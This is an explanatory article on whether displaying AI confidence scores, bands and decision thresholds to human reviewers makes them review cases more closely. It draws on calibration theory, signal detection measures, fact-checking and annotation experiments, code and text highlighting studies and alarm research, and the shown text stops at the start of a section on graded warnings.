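# Showing AI confidence and decision thresholds to human reviewers: does it lead to closer review?

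## What do confidence bands and decision thresholds tell a reviewer?

Many AI systems recommend an action on a case, such as a photograph of a mole, a card payment or a defendant's record, and a human reviewer accepts or rejects the recommendation. The screen often shows a number, a colour, or a word such as "low" or "high" beside the recommendation. Designers add these displays hoping that reviewers will pass clear cases quickly and slow down on doubtful ones.

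*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes systems. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts oversight as effective only if the person's involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. A warning colour would not meet that standard if reviewers noticed it but outcomes stayed the same.

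A reviewer who sees the word "uncertain" may put more effort into the case, grow more sceptical of the advice, or get better at telling good advice from bad. Any of these effects can occur without the others, though people often treat them as one.

### One case, from score to screen

In an invented example, a dermatologist must decide whether to biopsy a mole, and a model trained to detect melanoma gives a photograph of the mole a score of −2.0. The score is the model's raw output and need not be a probability. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) explains that the score from a support vector machine, a common type of model, is a signed distance from the boundary between the two classes, which has no meaning as a percentage.

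Developers therefore fit a calibration map, a curve that turns scores into probabilities, using past cases whose outcomes they know. A common choice is the logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w(s − m)))

Here s is the raw score, m is the score that should correspond to a 50% probability, and w sets how steeply the curve rises. With w = 1 and m = 0, a score of −2.0 becomes a 12% probability of melanoma.

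The software then compares the 12% with a decision threshold, the score at which the recommended action changes. If the threshold is 10%, the software recommends a biopsy. Finally, the display software finds the score's band, a range of scores that share one label or colour. If "low" covers everything under 25%, the dermatologist reads "Biopsy recommended. Risk: low."

The label and the recommendation are consistent, because the label describes how probable melanoma is, while the recommendation also depends on how bad it would be to miss one. Confidence is the system's stated probability that its own recommendation is correct, so a screen that printed "88% confident" next to "biopsy recommended" would mislead. The 88% is the model's probability that the mole is harmless, and the chance that the biopsy finds a melanoma is 12%.

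People use "confidence band" to mean two different things. One is a score band. Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) tested score bands in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, using a display that gave each suggested label for a picture a percentage and a coloured bar: green for 76–100%, yellow for 51–75%, orange for 26–50% and red for 0–25%. The other is an uncertainty interval, a range around a single estimate that shows how far off it may be, such as "12%, plausibly between 6% and 20%".

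For the mole, an interval of 6% to 20% puts the recommendation in doubt because it includes the 10% threshold, whereas an interval of 11% to 13% would not. A reviewer who sees only the label "low" can't tell which interval applies. Intervals are also harder to produce. Subramanian and colleagues note that deep learning, the technique behind most image recognition, has no well-established method for computing them, although researchers are working on several.

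### Where the threshold comes from

Deciding what to do requires knowing both the probability and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the example of a predicted prostate cancer risk of 40%. A doctor cannot use that prediction to decide whether to order a biopsy without knowing whether 40% is high or low for that purpose.

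Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a biopsy on a harmless mole) and C_FN the cost of a miss (a melanoma left in place). The subscripts stand for false positive and false negative. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing, and let p be the probability of melanoma. A biopsy is a mistake only if the mole is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the mole alone is a mistake only if it is a melanoma, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. The biopsy is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

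(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

and solving for p gives the threshold:

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold t is 0.5 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, t = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10, the 10% used in the example. Silva Filho and colleagues work through a case where a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, which gives a threshold of 0.8.

Elkan (2001) gave the argument in general form in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and stressed that it can be right to act as if the less probable answer were true, which people find odd. For example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The costs in Elkan's argument can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness.

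The formula also works backwards, so a threshold of t implies that a missed case is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false alarm. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but not below it treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Medical thresholds can be far below 50%. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert or for further tissue tests. A 5% threshold weights a missed malignancy about 19 times as heavily as a needless referral, and a 30% threshold about 2.3 times as heavily. Software defaults don't reflect these judgments. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a documentation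 page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the library's default as 0.5 and warns that this is most likely not the best choice for a given task.

The threshold can also change from case to case because the costs do. In Elkan's card-payment example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $1,000 payment at about 4%. A screen that showed the same threshold for every payment would be wrong for most of them.

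For a human reviewer, the threshold is a starting point. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that using t as the cutoff is the best strategy if the probabilities are accurate and the decision rests on the score alone, but reviewers are there because they can use more than the score. A dermatologist who recognises a harmless type of mole, for example, may be right to leave it alone at 12%.

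### Uncertain cases and borderline cases

The mole at 12% is a borderline case because its score is close to the decision threshold. It is not uncertain in the usual sense, because the model's probability is far from 50%. When the threshold is 50%, borderline cases are also uncertain ones, which is probably why people so often treat the two as the same.

Which kind of case deserves a reviewer's time depends on how much a check can be expected to gain. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, calculate this for equal costs. Software that acts on the more likely answer is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A perfect reviewer would remove that error, so the gain is greatest when p is 50%. They don't cover unequal costs, but the same reasoning applies. The expected cost of the software's best action is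 then p × C_FN or (1 − p) × C_FP, whichever is smaller, and it peaks at the decision threshold. The table shows this expected cost for four moles, counting a needless biopsy as 1 and a miss as 9.

| Probability of melanoma | Recommendation at t = 0.10 | Uncertain (near 50%)? | Borderline (near 10%)? | Expected cost that a perfect check removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Leave | No | No | 0.18 |
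| 12% | Biopsy | No | Yes | 0.88 |
| 50% | Biopsy | Yes | No | 0.50 |
| 95% | Biopsy | No | No | 0.05 |

Checking the mole with a 12% chance of melanoma is more useful than checking the one with a 50% chance, because at 12% a little more evidence could settle whether to biopsy, either way. At 50%, a biopsy is clearly warranted, and a longer look at the photograph will seldom change that.

These figures assume, as Muric and Minton do, that the reviewer never errs. A real reviewer gains less everywhere, and the order could change if people find the borderline moles especially hard to judge. Costs can move the peak, and Muric and Minton show that it also moves away from 50% when an organisation aims for a high F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the system flags.

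A display can flag cases where the diagnosis is uncertain but miss those near the decision threshold, or the reverse. A screen that colours each mole by the probability of the likelier diagnosis flags the mole at 50% but shows the 12% mole as a confident 88%. A screen with a line at 10% draws attention to the 12% mole but shows nothing unusual about the one at 50%. Under the four-colour scheme that Subramanian and colleagues tested, probabilities of 2% and 12% would both be red, although the recommended actions differ. Designers face the same choice when a system sends every case between two thresholds to a person, because they must decide where to centre that range.

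### Calibration, and why it is not enough

All of this arithmetic assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the cases given a 12% probability, for example, 12% should be positive. A single case can't show whether a model is calibrated, because a mole given a 12% probability of melanoma can turn out to be melanoma even if the 12% was correct.

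The usual test sorts cases into confidence bands and compares each band with how often the predicted event happened. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce an early example, published by Hallenbeck in 1920, that covers 123 rain forecasts. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts that put its chance at 40–49%, so the forecaster seems to have guessed slightly too low. But one fewer rainy day would have made the figure 47%, inside the band, so a band of 15 cases is weak evidence in either direction. Wider bands hold more cases and give steadier frequencies, but they group unlike cases together.

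Here is an invented model that is perfectly calibrated on 1,000 moles, 100 of them melanomas.

| Band | Stated probability | Moles | Melanomas | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| Medium | 15% | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| High | 56% | 100 | 56 | 56% |

A second model could give every mole a probability of 10%. It would also be perfectly calibrated, since exactly 100 of the 1,000 moles are melanomas, but it would be useless because it only reports the base rate, the share of melanomas among all the moles. Suppose a miss counts as nine and a false alarm as one. A clinic that follows the three-band model takes 300 biopsies, 214 of them unnecessary, and misses 14 melanomas, for a weighted total of 340. With the base-rate model, the total is 900 whether the clinic biopsies every mole or none.

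The second model has what Silva Filho and colleagues call refinement loss, the loss from giving the same probability to cases with different outcomes. A reviewer may therefore see calibrated probabilities and still have no reason to look harder at one case than at another.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds fail to guarantee error rates when the model's probabilities are overconfident. An overconfident model can still rank cases correctly. Elkan observes that naive Bayes, a simple method, usually does so even though its probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, and recommends finding a threshold that works for it by trial on real data.

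Two moles at 12% can also be doubtful for different reasons:

- Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the case itself: the photograph does not contain enough to settle the diagnosis, and the best possible model would still make mistakes with it. Only new information, such as a tissue sample, can reduce it.
- Epistemic uncertainty lies in the model's ignorance: its training included too few moles of this type, say, and a better model would give a more accurate probability from the same photograph. A dermatologist who knows that type of mole may be able to supply what the model lacks.

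A single percentage mixes the two, so the reviewer cannot tell from it whether to look more closely at the photograph or order another test.

### What counts as closer review

Closer review means that a reviewer spends more time on a case, consults more evidence or does more independent checking. An organisation can look for it in its logs, which may record how many minutes the reviewer spent, what evidence they opened (such as earlier photographs or the patient's history), what edits they made to a draft finding, and whether they overrode (rejected) the recommendation.

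Review time, files opened, edits and overrides are all imperfect measures of how closely someone reviews a recommendation. The recorded time may include a phone call, people open files without reading them, and an edit may change only the wording. Overrides are the weakest evidence of the four because they record disagreement rather than effort. A reviewer who rejected every third recommendation without reading it would have a high override rate.

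Effort and accuracy also can't be used as measures of each other. Subramanian and colleagues asked 201 people online to identify plants and animals in 32 pictures with suggestions from an AI system. Participants who also saw the percentages and coloured bars got 57% right, compared with 52% for those who saw only the suggestions, but both groups spent an average of 10 seconds per picture on the answers they gave with the AI's help.

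In Benk and Miller's (2026) *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Those who received a plain AI recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average. Those who received only tools for exploring the evidence and its uncertainty, with no recommendation, took 48.5 seconds. Despite the extra time, accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs.

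### Separating scepticism from discernment

Researchers separate a reviewer's general leaning from the ability to tell good advice from bad by means of signal detection theory, a framework for describing how well an observer picks out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, brought it to human oversight, and Berger and colleagues follow them in treating correct advice as the signal. A hit is then a piece of correct advice that the reviewer accepts, and a correct rejection is a piece of wrong advice that the reviewer turns down. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. (Berger and colleagues call the rate of over-reliance the false alarm rate, which is easy to confuse with the needless biopsies above.)

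Two numbers summarise the pattern. Let H be the share of correct advice that the reviewer accepts and F the share of wrong advice that the reviewer accepts. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.85) ≈ 1.04. A reviewer who cannot tell good advice from bad accepts both equally often and has a d′ of zero. The value of c is negative when a reviewer leans towards accepting advice and positive when they lean towards rejecting it.

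Suppose a reviewer handles 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are correct and 20 wrong. The clinic then adds an uncertainty display. The table shows the reviewer's results before the change and two possible results after it.

| | Before the display | After: more sceptical | After: more discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (hits) | 68 | 56 | 72 |
| Correct advice rejected (under-reliance) | 12 | 24 | 8 |
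| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct rejections) | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Overrides | 22 | 38 | 22 |
| Right final decisions | 78 | 70 | 86 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.81 |
| Response bias c | −0.52 | 0.00 | −0.38 |

The sceptical reviewer overrides far more often and catches four more of the system's errors, but d′ hardly changes, and the reviewer rejects so much good advice that correct decisions fall from 78 to 70. A manager who tracked only overrides and caught errors would wrongly call the display a success. The discerning reviewer catches the same 14 errors with no more overrides than before. Neither column shows how long the reviewer spent, and either result could occur with or without closer review.

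Values of d′ and c depend on which decisions a study counts. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments and counted only the cases in which person and AI disagreed at first. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Those rates work out to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which indicate poor discernment and a clear leaning towards rejection. A study that also counted the cases in which the two agreed from the start would find far more acceptance, and could report that the same people leaned towards acceptance.

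Benk and Miller use yet another definition of the signal, in which a hit means spotting a theme that is actually present. Their c therefore describes how readily people said there was a theme, regardless of what the AI recommended. Plain recommendations lowered c by 0.19 relative to working without AI, while d′ did not differ significantly between designs. Benk and Miller call this shift in c a hidden bias.

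That name may be too harsh. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best possible reviewer applies a looser standard of evidence when the system has raised an alert than when it has not. Reviewers who use the advice well will therefore shift their standard somewhat in response to it. Berger and colleagues likewise find that no single value of c is ideal for a reviewer, because leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate.

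Scoring is also harder when one kind of error is worse than the other, because advice in these counts is usually classed as right or wrong by the outcome. If the AI recommends a biopsy for 100 moles that each have a 12% chance of being melanoma, about 88 will prove harmless, and those recommendations will be counted as wrong. A reviewer who rejected all 100 would be scored as right about 88 times but would miss about 12 melanomas. If a missed melanoma is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, rejecting all the advice does about 108 units of harm, compared with 88 for following it.

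## Do reviewers look harder at cases marked uncertain?

The gains for the four moles were calculated for a reviewer who never makes mistakes. If the reviewer can make mistakes, the value of a check depends on how the reviewer's judgment compares with the model's.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a model states a calibrated probability x that a claim is true. A reviewer who simply follows the model calls the claim true when x is above 50% and false when it is below, and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The reviewer could also investigate the claim independently. Let q be the probability that the investigation gives the right answer, whether the claim is true or false. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly and the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's, the investigation raises the chance of a correct decision by

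gain = max(0, q − max(x, 1 − x))

The table shows the gain for a reviewer whose check is right 80% of the time.

| Model's probability x | Right if the reviewer follows the model | Right if the reviewer also checks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The gain is zero at 90% because a check of this quality should not change the decision there. The odds that the claim is true start at 9 to 1. A result of "false" is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true (0.8 against 0.2), so that result cuts the odds to 9 to 4, and "true" is still the better answer. At 70%, the odds start at 7 to 3 and the same result cuts them to 7 to 12, so the reviewer should switch to "false".

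If reviewers respond sensibly to the number, their effort should peak at the doubtful cases and fall at the confident ones. (With unequal costs the peak moves to the decision threshold, as it did for the mole at 12%.)

Suppose the same reviewer sees no number and knows only that 65% of the claims are true. A check then adds 0.15 on every claim. Showing x raises the value of a check to 0.30 at 50% and lowers it to zero at 90%. So a display should draw extra effort to doubtful cases and reduce effort on clear ones. An experiment that only compares doubtful cases with clear ones can't separate these effects, because reviewers would spend longer on the doubtful cases even if they had only spent less time on the clear ones.

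### Fact-checkers who see a probability

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) tested the prediction on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia, 65.4% of which were true. Beside each statement, they saw an AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. They entered their own probability on a slider and learned the right answer before moving on. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and accuracy also improved their odds in a $20 lottery.

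Agarwal and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. They calibrated its raw scores by sorting them into 200 bins and replacing each score with the share of true statements in its bin. They told participants that the probabilities were calibrated and quizzed them on it. Few reviewers in ordinary jobs get probabilities this reliable or have them explained this carefully.

As predicted, participants put in less effort when the AI was more confident. They spent an average of 46.8 seconds on each statement, and about 40% less time when the AI gave 100% confidence than when it gave 50%. They also clicked the search link less and consulted fewer outside sources. Tatasciore and colleagues likewise found that people took longer to decide when the advice was low-confidence.

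When the AI's number was 50%, no better than a coin toss, participants classified 62% of statements correctly. This directly estimates q for these reviewers at 0.62, well short of 0.8. At that q, according to the formula, a check has value only when the AI's number is between 38% and 62%. Participants actually beat the AI over a somewhat wider range, from 33% to 69%, perhaps because some searches found much stronger evidence than others.

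Outside that range, participants did worse than if they had copied the AI. Their overall accuracy was still close to the AI's (73.5% against 73.3% for the AI alone) because they did better than the AI on statements where its confidence was low and worse where it was high.

People looked less closely at cases where the AI was confident, yet they still overrode its advice too often, so less review doesn't necessarily mean more deference. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to participants' overconfidence in what they had found out or remembered themselves. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. They estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting participants to give the AI's number its proper weight would add only 0.1.

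### What happened when the number was missing

Two things besides extra care at 50% could explain the 40% gap. Participants may have taken less care at 100%, and the statements on which the AI was confident were also slightly easier for people. A second stage, in September 2024, helps to separate these explanations. Another 2,000 people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. Under two of the policies, the software decided the confident cases itself and people saw only the rest. The table counts those automated cases as taking zero seconds.

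| Policy | What participants saw | Correct decisions | Average time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, no automation | Only that about 65% of statements are true | 68.9% | 48.3 s |
| Full disclosure, no automation | The exact probability | 72.3% | 44.6 s |
| Stoplight, no automation | One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | 72.5% | 44.6 s |
| No disclosure, with automation | 57% for every statement left to them | 74.7% | 16.0 s |
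| Full disclosure, with automation | The exact probability, on statements between 33% and 69% | 74.9% | 20.0 s |

When people made every decision, showing them the exact probability raised their accuracy by about three and a half percentage points and reduced the time they spent on each statement by nearly four seconds.

Showing the AI's probability reduced participants' effort mostly on cases where the AI was confident. For each range of probability, this table gives the change in effort among participants who saw the number, compared with those who didn't.

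| Change in effort | AI below 25% | AI from 25% to 75% | AI above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per statement | −4.4 s | −1.0 s | −7.0 s |
| Consulted an outside source (percentage points) | −7.4 | −2.9 | −10.6 |
| Clicked the search link (percentage points) | −3.9 | −1.9 | −8.0 |

The middle column compares participants who saw that the AI was unsure with participants who saw nothing. Its entries would be positive if a low confidence number led people to check more. If anything, the participants who saw one checked slightly less. The one-second drop in time is within the margin of error, but the drops in outside sources and clicks are not.

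But that middle range includes statements at 30% and 70%, where the number makes a check less valuable than it would be without a display, so the average could hide some extra effort close to 50%. The time difference is also uncertain. Participants sped up as they went along, and when Agarwal and colleagues used only the first policy each person encountered, the difference between full disclosure and no disclosure disappeared. That comparison uses a fifth of the data and is too imprecise to rule out a saving of four seconds.

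The drop in effort did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often participants' own evidence, without the AI's number, would have led to the right answer. This rate fell by 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated below 25% and barely changed on the others. The harm may be greater in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite Dell'Acqua (2022), who found in an experiment with recruiters that more precise AI advice cut effort by nearly 40%.

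The results from the two policies with automation support the same conclusion. Once the software had taken the confident cases, showing people the exact probability on the rest improved accuracy by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. So most of the display's benefit seems to come from confident cases, where the number more or less gives people the answer, and hardly any from closer review of doubtful ones. People also didn't slow down much when they got only doubtful cases. The full-disclosure version left them about 45% of the statements, which works out to roughly 44 seconds on each.

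### Three levels instead of a number

In their stoplight policy, Agarwal and colleagues split the probability scale into three bands at 40% and 68%, the cut-offs with the best predicted accuracy, and showed reviewers the average for the band instead of the exact probability. Reviewers were correct 72.5% of the time under this policy and 72.3% of the time with exact probabilities, with no difference in the time they took.

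Coarse information can reduce accuracy so little because of the shape of the accuracy curve. Let V(x) be the share of decisions that people get right when they see the probability x. If V is a straight line within a band, the average of V(x) over the band equals V at the band's average. Showing everyone "57%" for all cases between 40% and 68% then produces the same overall accuracy as showing the exact figures. In the first stage, V was close to three straight lines that met near the cut-offs. If V bent sharply inside a band, showing only the band's average would lower accuracy.

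The name is a little misleading, because participants saw one of three calibrated percentages rather than a colour or a word. Agarwal and colleagues chose this format to keep out the effects of wording. The result supports coarse displays whose meaning is clear, but it leaves open whether people would read a yellow light as 57% or ignore it, as operators have ignored the middle level of some graded alarms.

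### The same experiment with a 2026 model

GPT-4o was a leading model in mid-2024, and AI fact-checkers have improved a great deal since. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recalculated their results for 5,000 of the statements with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model with web access, as the fact-checker. They recruited no new participants and assumed that people would respond to a given probability as participants had in 2024.

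| | GPT-4o, 2024 | GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People see the number and decide everything | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best mix of automation and people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people in the best mix | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People who saw the AI's confidence and had the final say did slightly better than the older model. They would do more than three points worse than the newer one, because far more statements fall in the range where people override good advice. Even with the best division of statements between people and the model, most of those left to people are at confidence levels where a person is barely better than the model.

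These figures assume that people would treat a 2026 model as participants treated GPT-4o, but they could well trust it more and override it less. Agarwal and colleagues also checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors on the benchmark and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels. Both points suggest that the right-hand column is rough. Even so, the direction is hard to dispute, because a better model leaves fewer cases in which an ordinary person's check is useful.

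### Coloured borders on boxes

Fact-checkers saw one statement at a time, so a display could only change how long they looked at each one. When reviewers see many items at once, marking one as uncertain can also shift their attention from one item to another.

In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied people who correct the boxes that a computer-vision system draws around cars, pedestrians and cyclists in street photographs. The system can label a car with high confidence and still draw the box in the wrong place, so its confidence in the label doesn't tell an annotator which boxes to adjust. The researchers used a model to estimate the uncertainty in each box's position, and coloured the border on a scale from blue (certain) to red (uncertain). They recruited 120 people online and gave each 15 images, with coloured boxes for half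 the participants and plain boxes for the rest.

The study measured quality by overlap, which is the area shared by the annotator's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. The system's own boxes scored 86.9% on average. Annotators with plain boxes raised this to 88.28%, and annotators with coloured borders raised it to 88.98%. The group with coloured borders was also faster, taking 24.76 seconds per image compared with 26.69.

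The pattern of edits changed more than either average. Annotators with plain boxes tended to adjust boxes that were already well placed and leave the doubtful ones alone. For each one-unit increase on a logarithmic scale of uncertainty, the odds that annotators changed a box fell by about a third with plain boxes but rose by about a third with coloured borders. The coloured borders seem to have moved effort to the right boxes and reduced the total time.

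Two things weaken this evidence. First, the annotators who saw colours were also told to pay particular attention to the high-uncertainty boxes, while still verifying all of them. The other group got no such hint. Some of the shift could therefore come from following the instruction, and that effect might fade over a working week (the task took about 20 minutes). Second, counting edits misses the boxes that annotators inspected but left unchanged.

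The averages are fragile too. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the expected direction, and found p = 0.015 for quality and p = 0.045 for time. In a two-tailed model that allowed for differences between annotators, the time saving had p = 0.086. When they also adjusted for the initial quality of the system's boxes, the quality gain shrank from 0.70 points to 0.40 (p = 0.136). Both effects remained significant on the medium and difficult images, with a quality gain of 0.55 points after the same adjustment (p = 0.040) and a time saving of 2.4 seconds (p = 0.042). That makes sense because these images have more to correct, but it is a secondary analysis of two-thirds of the images.

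Annotators who saw coloured borders also edited the blue boxes less often than the other group. This saves time if the uncertainty estimates are good, but if they are poor, annotators will miss errors in the blue boxes because they are no longer looking for them. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues warn that annotators may read a low-uncertainty border as an endorsement.

### Highlights in code

A long output from a language model can contain one wrong detail among many correct ones, and a single confidence score for the whole output doesn't show the reader which parts to check. Designers have therefore tried to mark the doubtful parts.

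An obvious way to mark uncertainty is to use the model's own probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested this with 30 programmers who had to fix code that an AI tool had written. The programmers saw the code with no highlights, with the least probable tokens highlighted, or with highlights on the tokens a programmer would most likely need to edit.

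Highlights based on token probability gave no benefit over plain code. Highlights based on predicted edits led to faster work and more targeted changes.

The difference arises because a token can have a low probability without being a mistake. When many names would suit a function, the model gives each one a low probability, even though nothing is wrong with any of them. In one of the paper's examples, the token-probability highlight falls on the function's name, while the mistake, a 1 that should have been −1, is elsewhere in the code. A programmer who follows the highlight wastes effort checking a name that is fine.

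Vasconcelos and colleagues built the predicted edits by giving the same pieces of faulty code to nine other programmers and recording which tokens they changed. Real products would not have this information. The experiment therefore shows what very good highlights can do on three small tasks, but not whether software could produce equally good ones for new code. The researchers suggest training on records of programmers' edits, which a company that runs a coding tool might have in large numbers.

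### Highlights in written answers

Newer experiments on ordinary text are less encouraging. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people who didn't work in medicine eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. Everyone read the same text and could follow its links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty marks. The others saw a bar showing the whole answer's uncertainty, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

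None of the three displays significantly changed how long people took or how many questions they got right. They did change what people did with the time:

- With the diagram of reasoning steps, people clicked a link on 32% of questions, against 56% in the group without marks, and searched the web on 25%, against 34%.
- With shaded words, people agreed with the AI on 73% of questions, against 67% without marks, and checked about as much.
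- With the single bar, neither agreement nor checking changed significantly, but people were less confident in their own answers.

In signal-detection terms, shading doubtful words mainly shifted response bias, making people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Without shading, they accepted about 83% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones (sensitivity d′ ≈ 0.9, bias c ≈ −0.5). With shading, they accepted about 89% and 57% (d′ ≈ 1.0, c ≈ −0.7). People presumably accepted more because a long answer with a few red words looks mostly sound.

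People who saw the step-by-step diagram checked less, but the checks they did make may have been better targeted. They clicked and searched less on right answers than on wrong ones, while Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference of that kind in the group without marks. But accuracy did not improve, and the researchers suggest that people treated the diagram, which was the AI's own account of how sure it was, as a substitute for outside evidence.

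Participants described closer review than the logs recorded. One participant with the single bar wrote that at around 50% "I had to really dig", but neither clicks nor searches rose significantly in that group.

Villavicencio and colleagues can't say how much of this is due to the level of detail, because each display also used a different way of estimating uncertainty. The shading came from token probabilities, which had already failed with programmers, and the percentages in the other displays came from asking the model how uncertain it was. Nobody calibrated the numbers against outcomes, except that the diagram's percentages went through an adjustment from earlier work. The questions were also so hard that one participant who reported careful web searches still got half of them wrong. The displays might help reviewers more with better numbers or easier questions.

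Some errors don't fit inside a single highlight. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to read AI-written articles, mark whatever seemed doubtful and explain their thinking as they went. One reader stopped at an article that gave 1054 as the year something was observed and, further on, 1968 as the year it was first detected. Either date might have looked fine without the other. Readers also hesitated over how much text to mark, and they tended to doubt whole passages when they knew little about the subject.

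In response, they built a tool that gathers doubtful passages into a ranked list, explains what may be wrong with each, and suggests what to do about it. In a test with 18 people who could make only a limited number of checks, participants used their checks better with the tool than with plain confidence marks, and found the work less demanding. The test compared two kinds of marks, so it doesn't show whether either is better than unmarked text. It does suggest that people who see confidence marks can still struggle to decide what to check.

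*SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for scoring individual claims in a model's answer, warns that readers may assume someone has checked any text that isn't highlighted. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to have a model answer the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. A model that repeats the same false claim every time gets a very low uncertainty score, so its most consistent errors appear without a highlight. *SpanUQ* did not test whether readers make this assumption about unhighlighted text, but it would fit with the way annotators left the blue boxes alone.

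All of these experiments concern labels, statements, boxes, code or text, and none put uncertainty marks on actions an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. A reviewer who approves such actions one after another may have less to inspect than a fact-checker, and a wrong approval may be irreversible, so it would be risky to assume that the results apply to these actions too.

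### More effort, or effort in other places?

Marks mostly shift people's effort between cases or reduce it. None of the experiments that compared marks with no marks found that people spent more time in total with marks. In fact-checking, people who saw the display put less effort into cases where the AI was confident, and researchers detected no increase in effort on doubtful ones. The coloured boxes are the best evidence that marks can also increase effort on doubtful items, though the instructions may have contributed to that increase.

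This may be partly because the fact-checkers and annotators had a fixed number of items and could leave when they finished, so saving time on clear cases let them leave sooner. Reviewers on an eight-hour shift can't go home early, so they might spend the saved time on doubtful cases. They might equally use it to clear the queue faster, especially if their employer counts cases per hour.

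## What did research on alarms and cockpit aids find about graded warnings?

The fact-checkers and annotators had a single task and no time limit. Operators in control rooms and cockpits usually have other work to do while they watch for warnings, so responding to a warning takes time away from that work. Researchers have studied alarms under these conditions for decades, and some have tested a middle level between "normal" and "alarm", which is effectively a score band.

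### Why alarms acquired a middle level

A simple alarm compares a reading with a threshold and goes off when the reading passes it. Designers usually set the threshold low because they consider a missed emergency worse than a false alarm, so many alarms are false. In some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft, well over half the alarms may be false (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated with a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*). People who have heard many false alarms respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

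In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm, which has at least two thresholds instead of one. With two thresholds, a reading above the higher one sets off an alarm, and a reading between them sets off a warning, which means only that something may be wrong. This gives operators more of the detector's information without making the detector more accurate. Sorkin and colleagues expected it to help most where operators could consult other information, because operators could act on alarms at once and check that information only after warnings.

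### Warnings with nothing to check

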